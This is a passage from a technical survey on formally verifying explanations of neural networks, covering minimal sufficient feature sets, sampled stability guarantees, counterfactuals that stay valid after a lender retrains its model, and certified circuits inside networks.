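The run that fixes the undecided features gives three features, but only x6 has a counterexample showing that it is needed. Either x7 or x9 might be unnecessary, and nothing in the explanation distinguishes them from x6. The other run sorts the features into invariants, which the verifier proved free; counterfactuals, for which it found an input with another label; and unknowns, which it couldn't settle. The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns, and a reader can give more weight to the counterfactuals. De Palma and Urban call this explanation verifier-optimal because it depends on what a particular verifier can settle.

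This ranks the features but lengthens the list from three to four. The extra feature, x8, is unnecessary. The first run proved that x6, x7 and x9 are enough, so x8 can vary as long as x7 stays fixed. Its counterexample appears only because x7 is varying too. The formal definition of a verifier-optimal explanation excludes such a feature, because it requires that the verifier fail to prove the label when any kept feature varies together with the invariants alone. So, contrary to its correctness theorem, the algorithm does not always return a verifier-optimal explanation, although the set it returns is always sufficient. A second pass that retries each counterfactual with the unknowns fixed would catch cases like x8.

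Leaving timed-out features free has the practical advantage that the free region keeps growing until a search finds a counterexample, which is usually much faster than waiting for another timeout. If the algorithm fixes those features instead, the region stops growing at about the size the verifier can handle and may never contain a counterexample. But when they stay free, the verifier will rarely prove anything more after the first timeout, because each later query includes the region on which it already timed out.

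### How far the faster algorithm reaches

FaVeX, the algorithm De Palma and Urban built around this idea, also reduces the time spent on queries. It begins with large batches of features and halves a batch whenever the proof fails. After the first failure on a single feature, it tests features one at a time, since further batches rarely succeed. It starts each query from the ReLU splits saved from the previous one. To look for a counterexample, it takes the input that came closest to changing the label in the previous query and varies only the newly freed feature.

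On small networks these changes save a lot of time without altering the result. For a traffic-sign classifier with two hidden layers of 50 units, the deletion algorithm took 688 seconds per image. VeriX+, an earlier algorithm that uses a binary search over batches, took 477 seconds, and FaVeX took 30. The average explanation had 287 features in all three cases. Most of the speedup came from the narrower search for counterexamples.

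Earlier algorithms had found minimal explanations only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. De Palma and Urban also tested two convolutional networks, CNN-3 with about 24,600 ReLUs and CNN-7 with about 230,000. These counts are for 32 × 32 colour images, and the versions for the smaller MNIST images have somewhat fewer. Each query had a time limit of 60 seconds.

| Network and data | Features kept, timeouts fixed | Time | Features kept, timeouts free | Of these, with a counterexample | Time |
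|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 248 | 45 min | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 461 | 150 min | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 452 | 239 min | 457 | 207 | 74 min |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 731 | 425 min | 733 | 467 | 109 min |

Fixing the timed-out features produced no counterexample for any image, even after seven hours of computation on CIFAR-10. The resulting sets are sufficient, but no feature in them has been shown to be necessary. Leaving the features free made the sets less than 3% larger, found hundreds of counterexamples and usually took about a quarter of the time or less. For one handwritten digit, the counterfactual pixels covered a small part of the picture and outlined a recognizable change into another digit.

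The averages for CNN-7 come from only three images per dataset. Its weights come from certified training, which makes networks easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably give worse results. Even so, the MNIST explanations contain 58% of the pixels, and the verifier left more than half of those undecided. Proving minimality at this scale would take a verifier that can decide those roughly 250 pixels per image.

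### Freeing many features at once

The deletion algorithm runs its queries one after another because two features that can each vary alone without changing the label may change it when they vary together. In the two-feature classifier, either feature can vary freely while the other stays fixed, but the label flips if both fall to zero. A program that tested the features in parallel and freed every one that passed would wrongly return the empty set.

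*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by certifying a whole batch of features at once. It uses a form of bound propagation with linear functions in place of intervals to compute, for each rival class, an upper limit on how far its score can exceed that of the true class. This limit is a baseline plus a separate term for each freed feature. The batch is safe to free if the limit is at most zero for every rival, which means that the terms for each rival must add up to no more than the negative of its baseline.

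In a worked example, two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20. Freeing each of three candidate features would use 2, 7 and 3 of the first budget, and 8, 4 and 3 of the second. A greedy rule repeatedly frees the feature whose largest share of any budget is lowest. It frees the third feature (30%) and then the first (40%), which together use 5 of the 10 and 11 of the 20. Freeing the second as well would bring the first total to 12, which is over budget, so it stays fixed. An exact solver can find the largest batch of features to free, but on the test networks the greedy rule came within about nine features of it on average and ran roughly ten times faster.

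The linear bounds are loose if every feature may vary at once. FAME therefore computes them for inputs in which at most m features change, then frees a batch of features. It repeats this with the freed features and at most m others allowed to vary, until no more features qualify. The remaining set is sufficient, but it is minimal only relative to these bounds. A final run of VeriX+ with an exact verifier makes it truly minimal.

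On three of the four test networks, the full procedure gave smaller explanations than VeriX+ alone. FAME without the final step was faster still, at 5 to 9 seconds per image. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, it found a set of 322 features in 7 seconds, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds to find a minimal set of 338. A minimal set can be larger than one not proven minimal because the two runs free the features in different orders. All four networks are small, with at most a few hundred ReLUs. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, where exact methods were too slow. However, the bounds become looser as networks get deeper.

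### Networks that make the smallest explanation easy

A different way to reduce the cost is to restrict the network. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network fᵢ and adds up the outputs, so the score is β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), and the label is positive when the score is at least 0. Freeing feature i can lower the score by at most

Δᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − min fᵢ(x̃ᵢ),

where the minimum is over the permitted values x̃ᵢ. The other features do not affect this drop. A group of features can therefore vary together exactly when their drops add up to no more than the score.

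Suppose the score is 1.05 and four features have drops of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. An algorithm that frees features in order of increasing drop can free the first three, for a total drop of 0.6, and leaves only the last in the explanation. An algorithm that frees the feature with the 0.9 drop first can then free only the one with the 0.1 drop, so its explanation contains the other two. Both explanations are minimal, but only the first is the smallest possible.

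*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm. A verifier bounds each drop, which takes little compute because each fᵢ is small and has one input. It then narrows the bounds until the features can be sorted. A binary search finds how far down the sorted list the algorithm can go. The number of queries to the full model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and the algorithm returns a smallest explanation.

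The table compares these results with those of FAME. FAME's baseline is VeriX+, and the baseline for the additive models is the deletion algorithm, starting with the features to which the output is least sensitive.

| Model | Method | Features | Baseline features | Time | Baseline time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | FAME with VeriX+ | 224 | 280 | 14 s | 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | FAME with VeriX+ | 114 | 160 | 34 s | 57 s |
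| Traffic signs, fully connected | FAME with VeriX+ | 333 | 313 | 9 s | 56 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | FAME with VeriX+ | 322 | 338 | 138 s | 185 s |
| Breast Cancer, additive | smallest explanation | 4.0 | 16.3 | 36 s | 637 s |
| Credit, additive | smallest explanation | 3.8 | 3.8 | 133 s | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC, additive | smallest explanation | 5.6 | 9.5 | 318 s | 250 s |

Of the models here, only the additive ones produce explanations that a person could read at a glance. The speed gain is less consistent. On FICO HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, the new algorithm was slower than the baseline. On the Credit data, a good feature order already gave explanations of nearly the same size, but without a proof that no smaller explanation would be enough.

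To measure what the proof adds, Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verification query with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced values of the feature, the usual way to plot and interpret such models. This took 5 to 7 seconds and gave explanations of about three features, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them on Credit and 25% on FICO HELOC. The sampled explanations were shorter than the verified ones largely because many were wrong, since evenly spaced samples can miss a narrow dip in fᵢ.

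Features cannot interact in an additive model, so no additive score equals max(x1, x2), for example. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models that include some interactions, and finds that the smallest explanation is still feasible to compute when the interactions are few and overlap little. For unrestricted networks, finding the smallest explanation is harder in the worst case than answering the verification queries.

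### Explanations aimed at one wrong label

Taking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is worse than taking it for a no-passing sign, so Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), let the user choose the wrong label to guard against. Their method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that label's score. It then finds the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can vary by ε while the true label stays ahead of the chosen one.

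On MNIST, ViTaX named 121 pixels on average in 12 seconds, while VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, named 472 in 700 seconds. On traffic signs, ViTaX named 31 in 47 seconds, and VeriX named 765 in 1,536 seconds. These figures aren't directly comparable because the guarantees differ. VeriX fixes the pixels it names and lets the others vary. ViTaX lets the named pixels vary and fixes the others, so its proof shows that the remaining 663 MNIST pixels are enough to rule out one other label. A short list from ViTaX also doesn't mean that the reason is concise. Wang and colleagues note that a robust network gives a long list, because many pixels can vary safely, while an empty list indicates a fragile decision.

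The ViTaX paper tested whether the named pixels are enough in the usual sense by holding them fixed and filling the rest of the image with pixels from pictures of the chosen wrong class. Over 500 repetitions, the prediction stayed away from that class in 97% of trials on MNIST and 70% on traffic signs, compared with 99% and 93% for VeriX. The 31 pixels on traffic signs are therefore often not sufficient. ViTaX instead helps answer whether the most sensitive pixels can change without causing one particular dangerous mistake.

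### Adding features back to a masked image

None of these verifiers can handle a large transformer, a type of network common in vision and language. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with sampling, which only requires running the model. It also changes the perturbation set, so that each feature outside the explanation either keeps its true value or is masked (set to zero), instead of taking nearby values.

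An explanation is hard stable with radius r if adding any r or fewer features to it leaves the label unchanged. In one example, an image transformer labels a masked photograph as a loggerhead sea turtle when given only the patches in the explanation. Adding three more patches from the photograph changes the label to coral reef. Hard stability is a form of sufficiency, because it concerns whether the named features keep the label while others vary. The word "stability" is misleading here, since attribution stability concerns changes in the map. Hard stability is defined relative to the label for the explanation alone, so a user must also run the model on the full image to check that it gets the same label.

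Before this, the only way to certify hard stability was multiplicative smoothing, which Xue and colleagues introduced in 2023. It averages the model's scores over copies of the input that keep each feature with probability λ. Adding a feature changes only the copies that keep it, so if scores lie between 0 and 1, it moves the average for any class by at most λ. The top class can lose λ while a rival gains λ, so r added features can close a gap of up to 2λr. The gap is never more than 1, so the method cannot certify more than r = 1/(2λ) added features. With λ = 0.25, this is two features, while an image in these experiments has 196 patches. The heavy masking also lowers the model's accuracy.

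Soft stability asks for less. The stability rate τ is the share of all the ways to add up to r features that leave the label unchanged, and a rate of 1 is the same as hard stability. To estimate it, Jin and colleagues draw N of these additions at random, each equally likely, run the model on each one, and count how often the label stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent samples, the estimate is off by more than an error e with probability at most 2·exp(−2Ne²). To keep this probability below δ, it is enough that

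N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²).

For an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence, δ is 0.1 and the formula gives 2.996/0.02 = 149.8, or 150 samples. If 141 of the 150 samples keep the label, the true rate is at least 84% with 90% confidence. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the model or the number of features, but halving the error to 0.05 raises it to 600.

If all the samples keep the label, far fewer are enough for a similar guarantee. When 22 out of 22 samples keep it, at most 10% of the additions change the label, again with 90% confidence. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, but it still allows exceptions. An explanation of 49 patches out of 196 leaves 147 to add, and there are about 530,000 ways to add up to three of them. Under the certificate, as many as 53,000 of these could change the label. Testing all of them would show whether any do, but there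 are about 10¹⁵ ways to add up to ten patches, which is too many to test.

The rate can also mislead at large radii. Every addition of up to r patches is equally likely, so the sample mostly contains the sizes with the most combinations. At r = 3, nearly all samples add exactly three patches. At r = 100, nearly all add between 55 and 92 of the 147 missing patches, so a high rate describes images with about half of the missing patches restored. It does not show what happens when exactly 100 patches are restored, or when the image is nearly complete.

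### Results on vision and language models

Jin and colleagues tested the transformer ViT and two residual networks on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. Each patch or word piece counted as one feature, and the explanation was the top-ranked 25% of features. They compared LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the predictions on masked copies), SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), two gradient-based methods and a random choice of features.

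On the vision models, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method beat the random choice. Both methods compute their scores from masked copies of the input, and the stability test also runs on masked copies, which may explain part of their lead. On RoBERTa, the methods had similar rates. Even similar explanations can differ in stability. For one image, LIME and SHAP chose heavily overlapping patches, but adding up to two patches left the label unchanged much more often for SHAP's choice.

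The sampled certificates stayed informative at radii where multiplicative smoothing could not certify anything. Applying light smoothing to the model (λ ≥ 0.5) still usually raised its stability rate, most clearly for residual networks, and reduced accuracy less than λ = 0.25 did. Transformers lost accuracy more gradually, probably because their training already includes random masking.

Jin and colleagues explain the gain by writing the masked model as a sum of terms, one for each group of features, where a term counts only when its whole group is present. Smoothing multiplies the term for a group of k features by λᵏ, which weakens the effects that depend on many features at once. They derive a lower bound on the stability rate, and smoothing multiplies the gap between that bound and 1 by λ. A higher lower bound does not prove that the true rate has risen, so their argument also relies on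 experiments.

### Several explanations for one decision

A decision usually has more than one minimal explanation. *FAME* gives an example in which {x1} and {x2, x3} are both minimal explanations of the same decision by a three-feature classifier. The number can also be very large. Suppose a classifier assigns a label exactly when at least 10 of 20 yes-or-no features are "yes", and all 20 are. Any 10 features are then sufficient and no 9 are, so there are 184,756 minimal explanations.

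Whoever chooses the order of deletion therefore has some control over which explanation appears. A lender could try to free an applicant's age first, and age would drop out whenever the other features are enough without it, so an explanation that omits age does not show that the model ignores it. The order also affects the explanation's length. On a small traffic-sign network, De Palma and Urban obtained explanations of 737 features with the order used by VeriX and 352 with their own.

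If freeing a single feature, with all the others fixed, can change the label, then that feature belongs to every sufficient set. One query per feature finds all such features, and the queries can run in parallel. The two-feature classifier has no such features, which correctly suggests that either feature can replace the other. Showing that a feature appears in no minimal explanation is much harder, because the proof must cover every possible set. A method that did this for networks of realistic size would support statements such as "age played no part in this decision", at least for the chosen radius.

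### Long explanations and unlikely inputs

Explanations of several hundred pixels are hard to read. They are this long partly because verification is loose, and partly because the remaining pixels may all change at once in the worst possible way. If small coordinated changes can fool a network, many pixels must be fixed whatever the verifier, so a long explanation can accurately describe a fragile model. De Palma and Urban found that a traffic-sign network with 50 units per layer needed 287 features at a radius of 0.1, while one with 10 units per layer needed 352 at half that radius. They attribute this to the larger network's greater robustness.

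What counts as "enough" also depends on the radius ε. In the FAME experiments on fully connected MNIST networks, fixing 224 pixels was enough to guarantee the label while the other 560 changed by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This does not prove that the label would stay the same if those 560 pixels were erased. A larger ε would bring the claim closer to the everyday meaning of sufficiency, but it cannot shrink the smallest explanation and may enlarge it.

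A box lets every feature vary independently, so it can include inputs that could never occur. On credit data, it may include applicants with more overdue accounts than total accounts. On images, it includes patterns of noise that no camera would produce. A worst-case proof still holds for realistic inputs, because it covers them too. But the impossible inputs can make the explanation longer than necessary, because a feature stays fixed even if the only counterexample is an impossible applicant.

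A stability rate estimated by sampling is an average over masked images, most of which are unlike anything in the model's training data. The rate for realistic inputs could be higher or lower, and more samples would not show which. A verifier restricted to plausible inputs, such as the images a trained generator can produce, could give shorter explanations with a worst-case guarantee, but the guarantee would cover a real input only if the generator can produce it.

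## Proving that a counterfactual still works after the model changes

A loan applicant earning £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan may need years to reach that income. If the bank retrains its model in the meantime, the new model may refuse the application again. Leofante (2023), in *Robust Explainable AI*, describes how honouring the old advice may contradict newer data, while withdrawing it upsets a person who followed it. The risk of a second refusal is high because counterfactual methods usually look for the smallest change that works. That change stops just past the boundary between refusal and approval, so a slight movement of the boundary can turn the approval back into a refusal.

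### Replacing every weight with a range

In *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2022) prove a counterfactual valid for every model that has the same architecture as the original and whose weights and biases have each moved by at most δ. They call these changes plausible model shifts. A follow-up, *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023), calls them bounded model shifts, which is more accurate because the definition doesn't require them to be likely.

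The proof replaces each weight w with the interval from w − δ to w + δ and computes the lowest score that any model with weights in these intervals could give the counterfactual. If that score still means approval, the counterfactual works for every model in which no weight has changed by more than δ. If it doesn't, some permitted model refuses the applicant, because the intervals cover exactly the permitted models. For ReLU networks, a solver finds the lowest score by branch and bound. The problem is NP-complete, according to *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), so no known method solves every case quickly.

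*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a single-neuron model that approves when the score −x1 + x2 is at least 0. Suppose x1 is debt and x2 is income, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant at (0.7, 0.5) scores −0.2, so the model refuses. Raising income to 0.7 brings the score to 0, which is just enough for approval.

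If each weight can move by up to 0.1, the worst model for this applicant has weights −1.1 and 0.9. It gives (0.7, 0.7) a score of −0.77 + 0.63 = −0.14, so the advice is not robust. With an income of 0.86, the worst score is −0.77 + 0.774 = 0.004, so every permitted model approves. In general, if each weight can move by up to δ, the applicant needs an income of at least 0.7 × (1 + δ)/(1 − δ).

| δ | Income needed | Rise from 0.50 |
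|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | above 1 | impossible |

Once δ exceeds about 0.18, no rise in income is enough by itself, and the applicant must also reduce the debt.

Jiang and colleagues add the condition that every permitted model must still refuse the original application. In the example, this holds for δ below 0.167. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) keeps the intervals but excludes any model in them that changes the original decision, so more counterfactuals can be certified. This exclusion is questionable for loans, because a new model might approve the old application and refuse the changed one, leaving an applicant who has already made the change without a loan.

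### What the certificate costs the applicant

Jiang and colleagues find a robust counterfactual by running an ordinary method, testing the result with intervals, and asking for a more distant one until the test succeeds. They tried this on networks with one hidden layer, trained on half of each dataset and later retrained on both halves. The table shows the results for 50 cases per dataset, using an exact search for the nearest counterfactual as the ordinary method.

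| Dataset | δ | Nearest counterfactual still valid | Certified one still valid | Distance compared with nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0% | 100% | 4.3 times |
| NO2 (air pollution) | 0.02 | 32% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| Small business loans | 0.11 | 4% | 100% | 2.6 times |
| Credit | 0.05 | 74% | 100% | 1.3 times |

The certificates alone do not explain these results. When Jiang and colleagues continued training on only the second half of the data, the weights moved by more than δ on all four datasets, and the paper warns that retraining on both halves may also move them by more than δ. The 100% is therefore an observation about one retrained model per dataset.

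The 2024 study compares two ways of choosing δ. The first measures how far the weights move when training continues on 10% of the new data. The second raises δ until every counterfactual in a validation set still works after full retraining. The second method gave much smaller values, close to how far the weights move when training continues on 2% of the new data. Jiang and colleagues then tested counterfactuals on 15 retrained networks for each of four datasets on income, reoffending and credit.

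The nearest counterfactuals remained valid in 22% to 63% of cases. Counterfactuals certified with the smaller δ remained valid in at least 99.8% of cases, but were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far from the original input as the nearest ones. With the larger δ, all remained valid, at 2.0 to 5.7 times the distance. The larger certificate covers more models, but it increased validity by at most 0.2 percentage points in these tests. If the same factors applied to the £15,000 rise in income, the required rise would be £21,000 to £35,000 with the smaller δ and £30,000 to £85,000 with the larger one.

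### A probability for ordinary retraining

A bound on the weights says little about retraining from scratch, which can change the weights a lot and the predictions hardly at all. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues therefore restrict the new model's outputs. They treat the new model as random and call a change "naturally occurring" if it meets three conditions:

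- At every input, the average output over the possible new models equals the current output.
- The variance of the output is small at realistic inputs.
- No model's output changes faster than a rate γ as the input moves.

The method draws k random points around the counterfactual, with noise of standard deviation σ in each feature. From the old model's output at each point it subtracts γ times the point's distance from the counterfactual. The average of the results is called the Stability. A new model's output at the counterfactual is at least the Stability minus a margin t, with probability at least

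1 − exp(−kt² / (32γ²σ²)).

If the Stability minus t is at least 0.5, the applicant very probably still gets the loan.

With k = 1,000, σ = 0.1, γ = 1 and t = 0.05, the formula gives a failure probability of at most 0.04%. But drawing more points from the old model cannot show how a new one will behave. For that, the theorem also assumes that each new model's average output around the counterfactual is close to the old model's average. The proof shows that this closeness carries over to the counterfactual itself. Retraining on a changed population could easily violate the assumption.

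The bound also quickly becomes vacuous. With 20 features and σ = 0.1, the random points lie about 0.44 from the counterfactual on average. Outputs cannot exceed 1, so the Stability is below 0.5 if γ is greater than about 1.1. Since γ is often unknown, the experiments replace the penalty with the observed difference between the old model's outputs at the counterfactual and each random point. The theorem does not cover this version.

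Adjusting counterfactuals to survive model changes works well as a heuristic. Hamman and colleagues trained 50 new models from different random starting weights for each of three datasets (HELOC, German Credit and fetal heart recordings). The nearest counterfactuals remained valid in 39% to 75% of cases and the adjusted ones in 98% to 100%, but the adjusted ones were 2.6 to 5.3 times as far from the original input. The paper also proves that no method can protect a counterfactual against someone who deliberately changes the model, because a new model can match the old one almost everywhere and still refuse that applicant.

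### How far retraining moves the weights

Distance between weights can be a misleading measure of how much a model has changed. In the two-feature network from earlier sections, ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5, swapping the two hidden units leaves every output unchanged, but the first unit's weights go from (0, 1) to (1, −1), so its second weight moves by 2. Retraining from a new random start can reorder units in this way. A certificate with δ = 2 would cover the swap, but it would also have to cover networks that refuse everyone.

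Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how much the weights of small networks change when the networks are retrained. A short pass of further training on new data moved the most-changed weight by 0.007 to 0.05, depending on the dataset. By the same measure, models trained from independent random starts differed by 0.62 to 0.96 on the two datasets where they checked. When they used a method to search for counterfactuals guaranteed to hold under shifts that large, it found none for any of the applicants they tried. Training from scratch on resampled data changed 4.9% of predictions on average, compared with 0.95% for random weight changes of at most 0.05.

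They then tested the same counterfactuals against eight kinds of model change, including new random starts, added data, flipped labels and different architectures. The table gives the average validity over all eight. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical spread.

| Method | What it guards against | Breast Cancer: valid | Distance | HELOC: valid | Distance |
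|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for a near counterfactual | nothing | 68% | 1.16 | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest approved training example | nothing | 95% | 1.55 | 83% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | most random weight changes within a measured δ | 59% | 0.69 | 95% | 0.36 |
| RNCE | every weight change up to 0.005 | 99% | 1.57 | 99% | 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | a sample of retrained models | 97% | 1.86 | 98% | 0.92 |
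| RobX | unstable outputs near the counterfactual | 100% | 1.92 | 100% | 0.96 |

RNCE (Jiang et al., 2024) picks the nearest training example that passes the interval test. Its certificate covers shifts of 0.005, smaller than even a short update produces, but its counterfactuals nearly always still worked after the model changed. On Breast Cancer, the nearest training example with the desired outcome did almost as well at almost the same distance, so much of the durability there probably comes from moving the input close to real examples with that outcome. On HELOC, the interval test helped more, raising the share that still worked by 16 percentage points while increasing the distance by about a tenth.

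APΔS, from *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees*, tests a counterfactual on 1,378 copies of the model with randomly shifted weights. If it works on all of them, then with 99.9% confidence it works on at least 99.5% of the models within δ. Random changes to many weights partly cancel out, so this test is much easier to pass than a worst-case one, and the counterfactuals can stay close to the original input. On Breast Cancer, where the measured δ was under 0.008, only 11% of the counterfactuals still worked after the model was retrained from a new random start. The method did far better on HELOC, where δ was about 0.05, but four datasets are too few to show that the larger δ was the reason.

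BetaRCE (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2025) samples models that have changed in the way the lender expects. In this benchmark it used 32 models retrained on resampled data. If all 32 approve a counterfactual chosen beforehand, we can be 95% confident that at least 91% of such models would approve it. But the search tests many candidates against the same 32 models, so that figure is somewhat optimistic. The guarantee also depends on the sampled models resembling the bank's next one, although the sample, unlike a weight bound, can include new architectures. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also uses an ensemble and lets the user set the minimum average probability of approval across it.

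### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even without new data, a bank may have to choose between equally accurate models that treat individuals differently. Suppose one approves when income is at least as high as debt, and another when income is at least 0.8. The applicant with debt 0.7 and income 0.5 can satisfy the first by raising income to 0.7, but needs 0.8 to satisfy both. If the models' approval regions do not overlap, no advice works for all of them. Leofante et al. (2023) join the models into one larger network whose output shows whether every model approves, and search it for a counterfactual. Deciding whether one exists within a given distance is NP-complete, as it already is for a single network. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) also handles models of different types, and looks for the change within the applicant's budget that gives the best result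 under the least favourable model.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, cover infinitely many near-optimal models at once. Take a linear model with fitted weights θ, and let H be the matrix that describes how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from θ. The models whose loss is within η of the best form approximately an ellipsoid. It is long in directions where the data barely constrain the weights and short where they constrain them tightly. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives an input x is

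θ·x − √(2η xᵀH⁻¹x).

The second term replaces the interval method's penalty, which in the one-neuron example is δ times the sum of the features. The new term is largest for inputs unlike the training data. The formula is simple enough that the search ran 10 to 1,000 times faster than competing methods. The proof holds for the ellipsoid, which exactly matches the near-optimal set only in special cases such as linear models with squared loss. For neural networks, the method varies only the last layer's weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model whose hidden layers have been retrained.

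*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) shows that the older sets of models don't match the set of near-optimal models. A bound on weight changes usually includes inaccurate models that no bank would deploy, so applicants have to change more than necessary. The set defined by naturally occurring change leaves out accurate models whose predictions vary a lot, so its guarantee can fail.

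### Sharing the burden with the lender

Besides increasing the distance applicants must move, robustness requirements can limit their options. Across 39 datasets and 7,020 runs, Ganesh and colleagues found that stronger requirements push people towards regions where approvals dominate the training data. These regions mostly reflect the majority group, so people from under-represented groups have fewer options and disparities between groups grow. A longer distance may be a fair trade for certainty, but these groups bear more of the burden.

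Ganesh and colleagues argue that the lender should share responsibility for keeping its advice valid. When it updates its model, it usually has several equally good candidates and can choose one under which more of its earlier advice still works. The lender also knows what it told each applicant, so it can test every candidate on all outstanding recommendations before deployment, without a certificate. If the best candidate would still reject 30 of 1,000 people who follow the advice, the lender can approve those 30 manually. A certificate remains useful where the lender cannot promise to honour its advice, or where an outside party wants assurance before the new model exists.

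### Measuring real model updates

All these experiments simulate updates by splitting public datasets, resampling them or changing the random initialization. A record of the successive models that lenders actually deploy is missing. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating δ from such a history. For each pair of versions, the record would need to include the largest weight change, whether training continued from the old weights or started from scratch, and the share of earlier recommendations that the new version still approves. A lender could compute all of this from stored models without involving any applicants.

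The versions compared should be as far apart as the time people take to act on a counterfactual. Twelve monthly updates that each move a weight by 0.02 can add up to 0.24, and in the one-neuron example no rise in income alone can be certified against a change that large. If lenders mostly continue training from old weights, and 95% of the total changes over a year stay below some δ, an interval proof at that δ would cover 95% of cases, and the lender could calculate the required counterfactual distance in advance. If they mostly train from scratch, no weight bound small enough to certify will cover the next model, and guarantees over sampled models or sets of near-optimal models are a better choice.

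## Proving claims about circuits inside a network

A circuit is a claim about the components between a network's inputs and outputs, whereas a counterfactual concerns only the inputs and outputs themselves. The components can be neurons, convolutional filters, transformer attention heads, or the connections between them, known as edges. Circuit discovery usually starts from a set of example inputs that share a behaviour, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles. A program scores the components on those examples, or removes them one by one, and keeps those that seem necessary for the behaviour. To test the result, it patches every component outside the circuit by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. The circuit passes the test if the output hardly changes.

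A circuit that matches the network on a set of examples may still disagree with it on a slightly different input. A different set of examples may produce a different circuit, and a component with a clear role on one input may behave differently on another. In 2026, researchers published a certificate against each of these problems, along with a method that rebuilds part of a network until a solver can check its circuit.

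### Comparing a circuit with the whole network

Hadad and colleagues certify that a circuit agrees with the full network within a tolerance δ by combining the two into one network with a shared input and running a verifier on it. In their main experiments, the region of inputs consists of small boxes around three images of the same class, and they patch every component outside the circuit with zero. The verifier searches the region for an input where the circuit's and the full network's scores for the correct class differ by more than δ. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuit is certified.

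The certificate depends on the patch as well as the circuit. In the two-feature network, the circuit that keeps ReLU(x2) and freezes the other unit at zero had a radius of 0.015 with a tolerance of 0.05. Freezing that unit at 0.02, its value at the input point, would increase the radius to 0.025.

To find a circuit, the program starts with the whole network and works from the last layer to the first. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the rest still agrees with the network. If the verifier finds a counterexample or reaches its 45-second limit, the component stays. The baseline follows the same procedure but checks agreement only on the three images themselves. The table shows averages over at least 100 circuits per dataset. "Robust" means that the verifier confirmed agreement over the whole region.

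| Data | Components | Kept by sampling | Robust | Time | Kept by proof | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

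The 100% figure is guaranteed by construction, because the procedure removes nothing without a proof. The low figures for the sampled circuits are more informative, as is the small number of extra components the proof required, about one to three on average. On CIFAR-10, the verified search took about 13,000 times as long.

The boxes are small, with each pixel moving by at most 0.015 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on traffic signs. When Hadad and colleagues raised the MNIST radius from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the verified ones grew from 16 to 29 of the network's 34 neurons, so they explain little about which parts matter.

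On MNIST, the tolerance is 2.0 and applies only to the correct class's score, so another class could overtake the correct class in the circuit without violating the certificate. Hadad and colleagues also tried a criterion closer to the label, requiring the correct class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up. Under that criterion, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits were robust, so the fragility of sampled circuits depends partly on how one defines agreement.

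### Patching with activations that can occur

Zero may be a value a component never produces, so a circuit that agrees with the network under zero patching may fail under a more natural patch. Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits over a range of patches. They run the circuit on a fixed image x and the full network on a second image z, which can be anywhere in a box around x. The components outside the circuit take the activations the network computes for z. The verifier searches for a z that moves the circuit's score more than δ away from the network's score on x.

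Circuits found with ordinary patches often failed this test. On CIFAR-10, 46% of those found with zero patches and 33% of those found with average activations passed. The verified circuits took an hour and a half each. Because the tolerance was only 0.1, they kept about 66 of the 72 filters, about as many as the other circuits.

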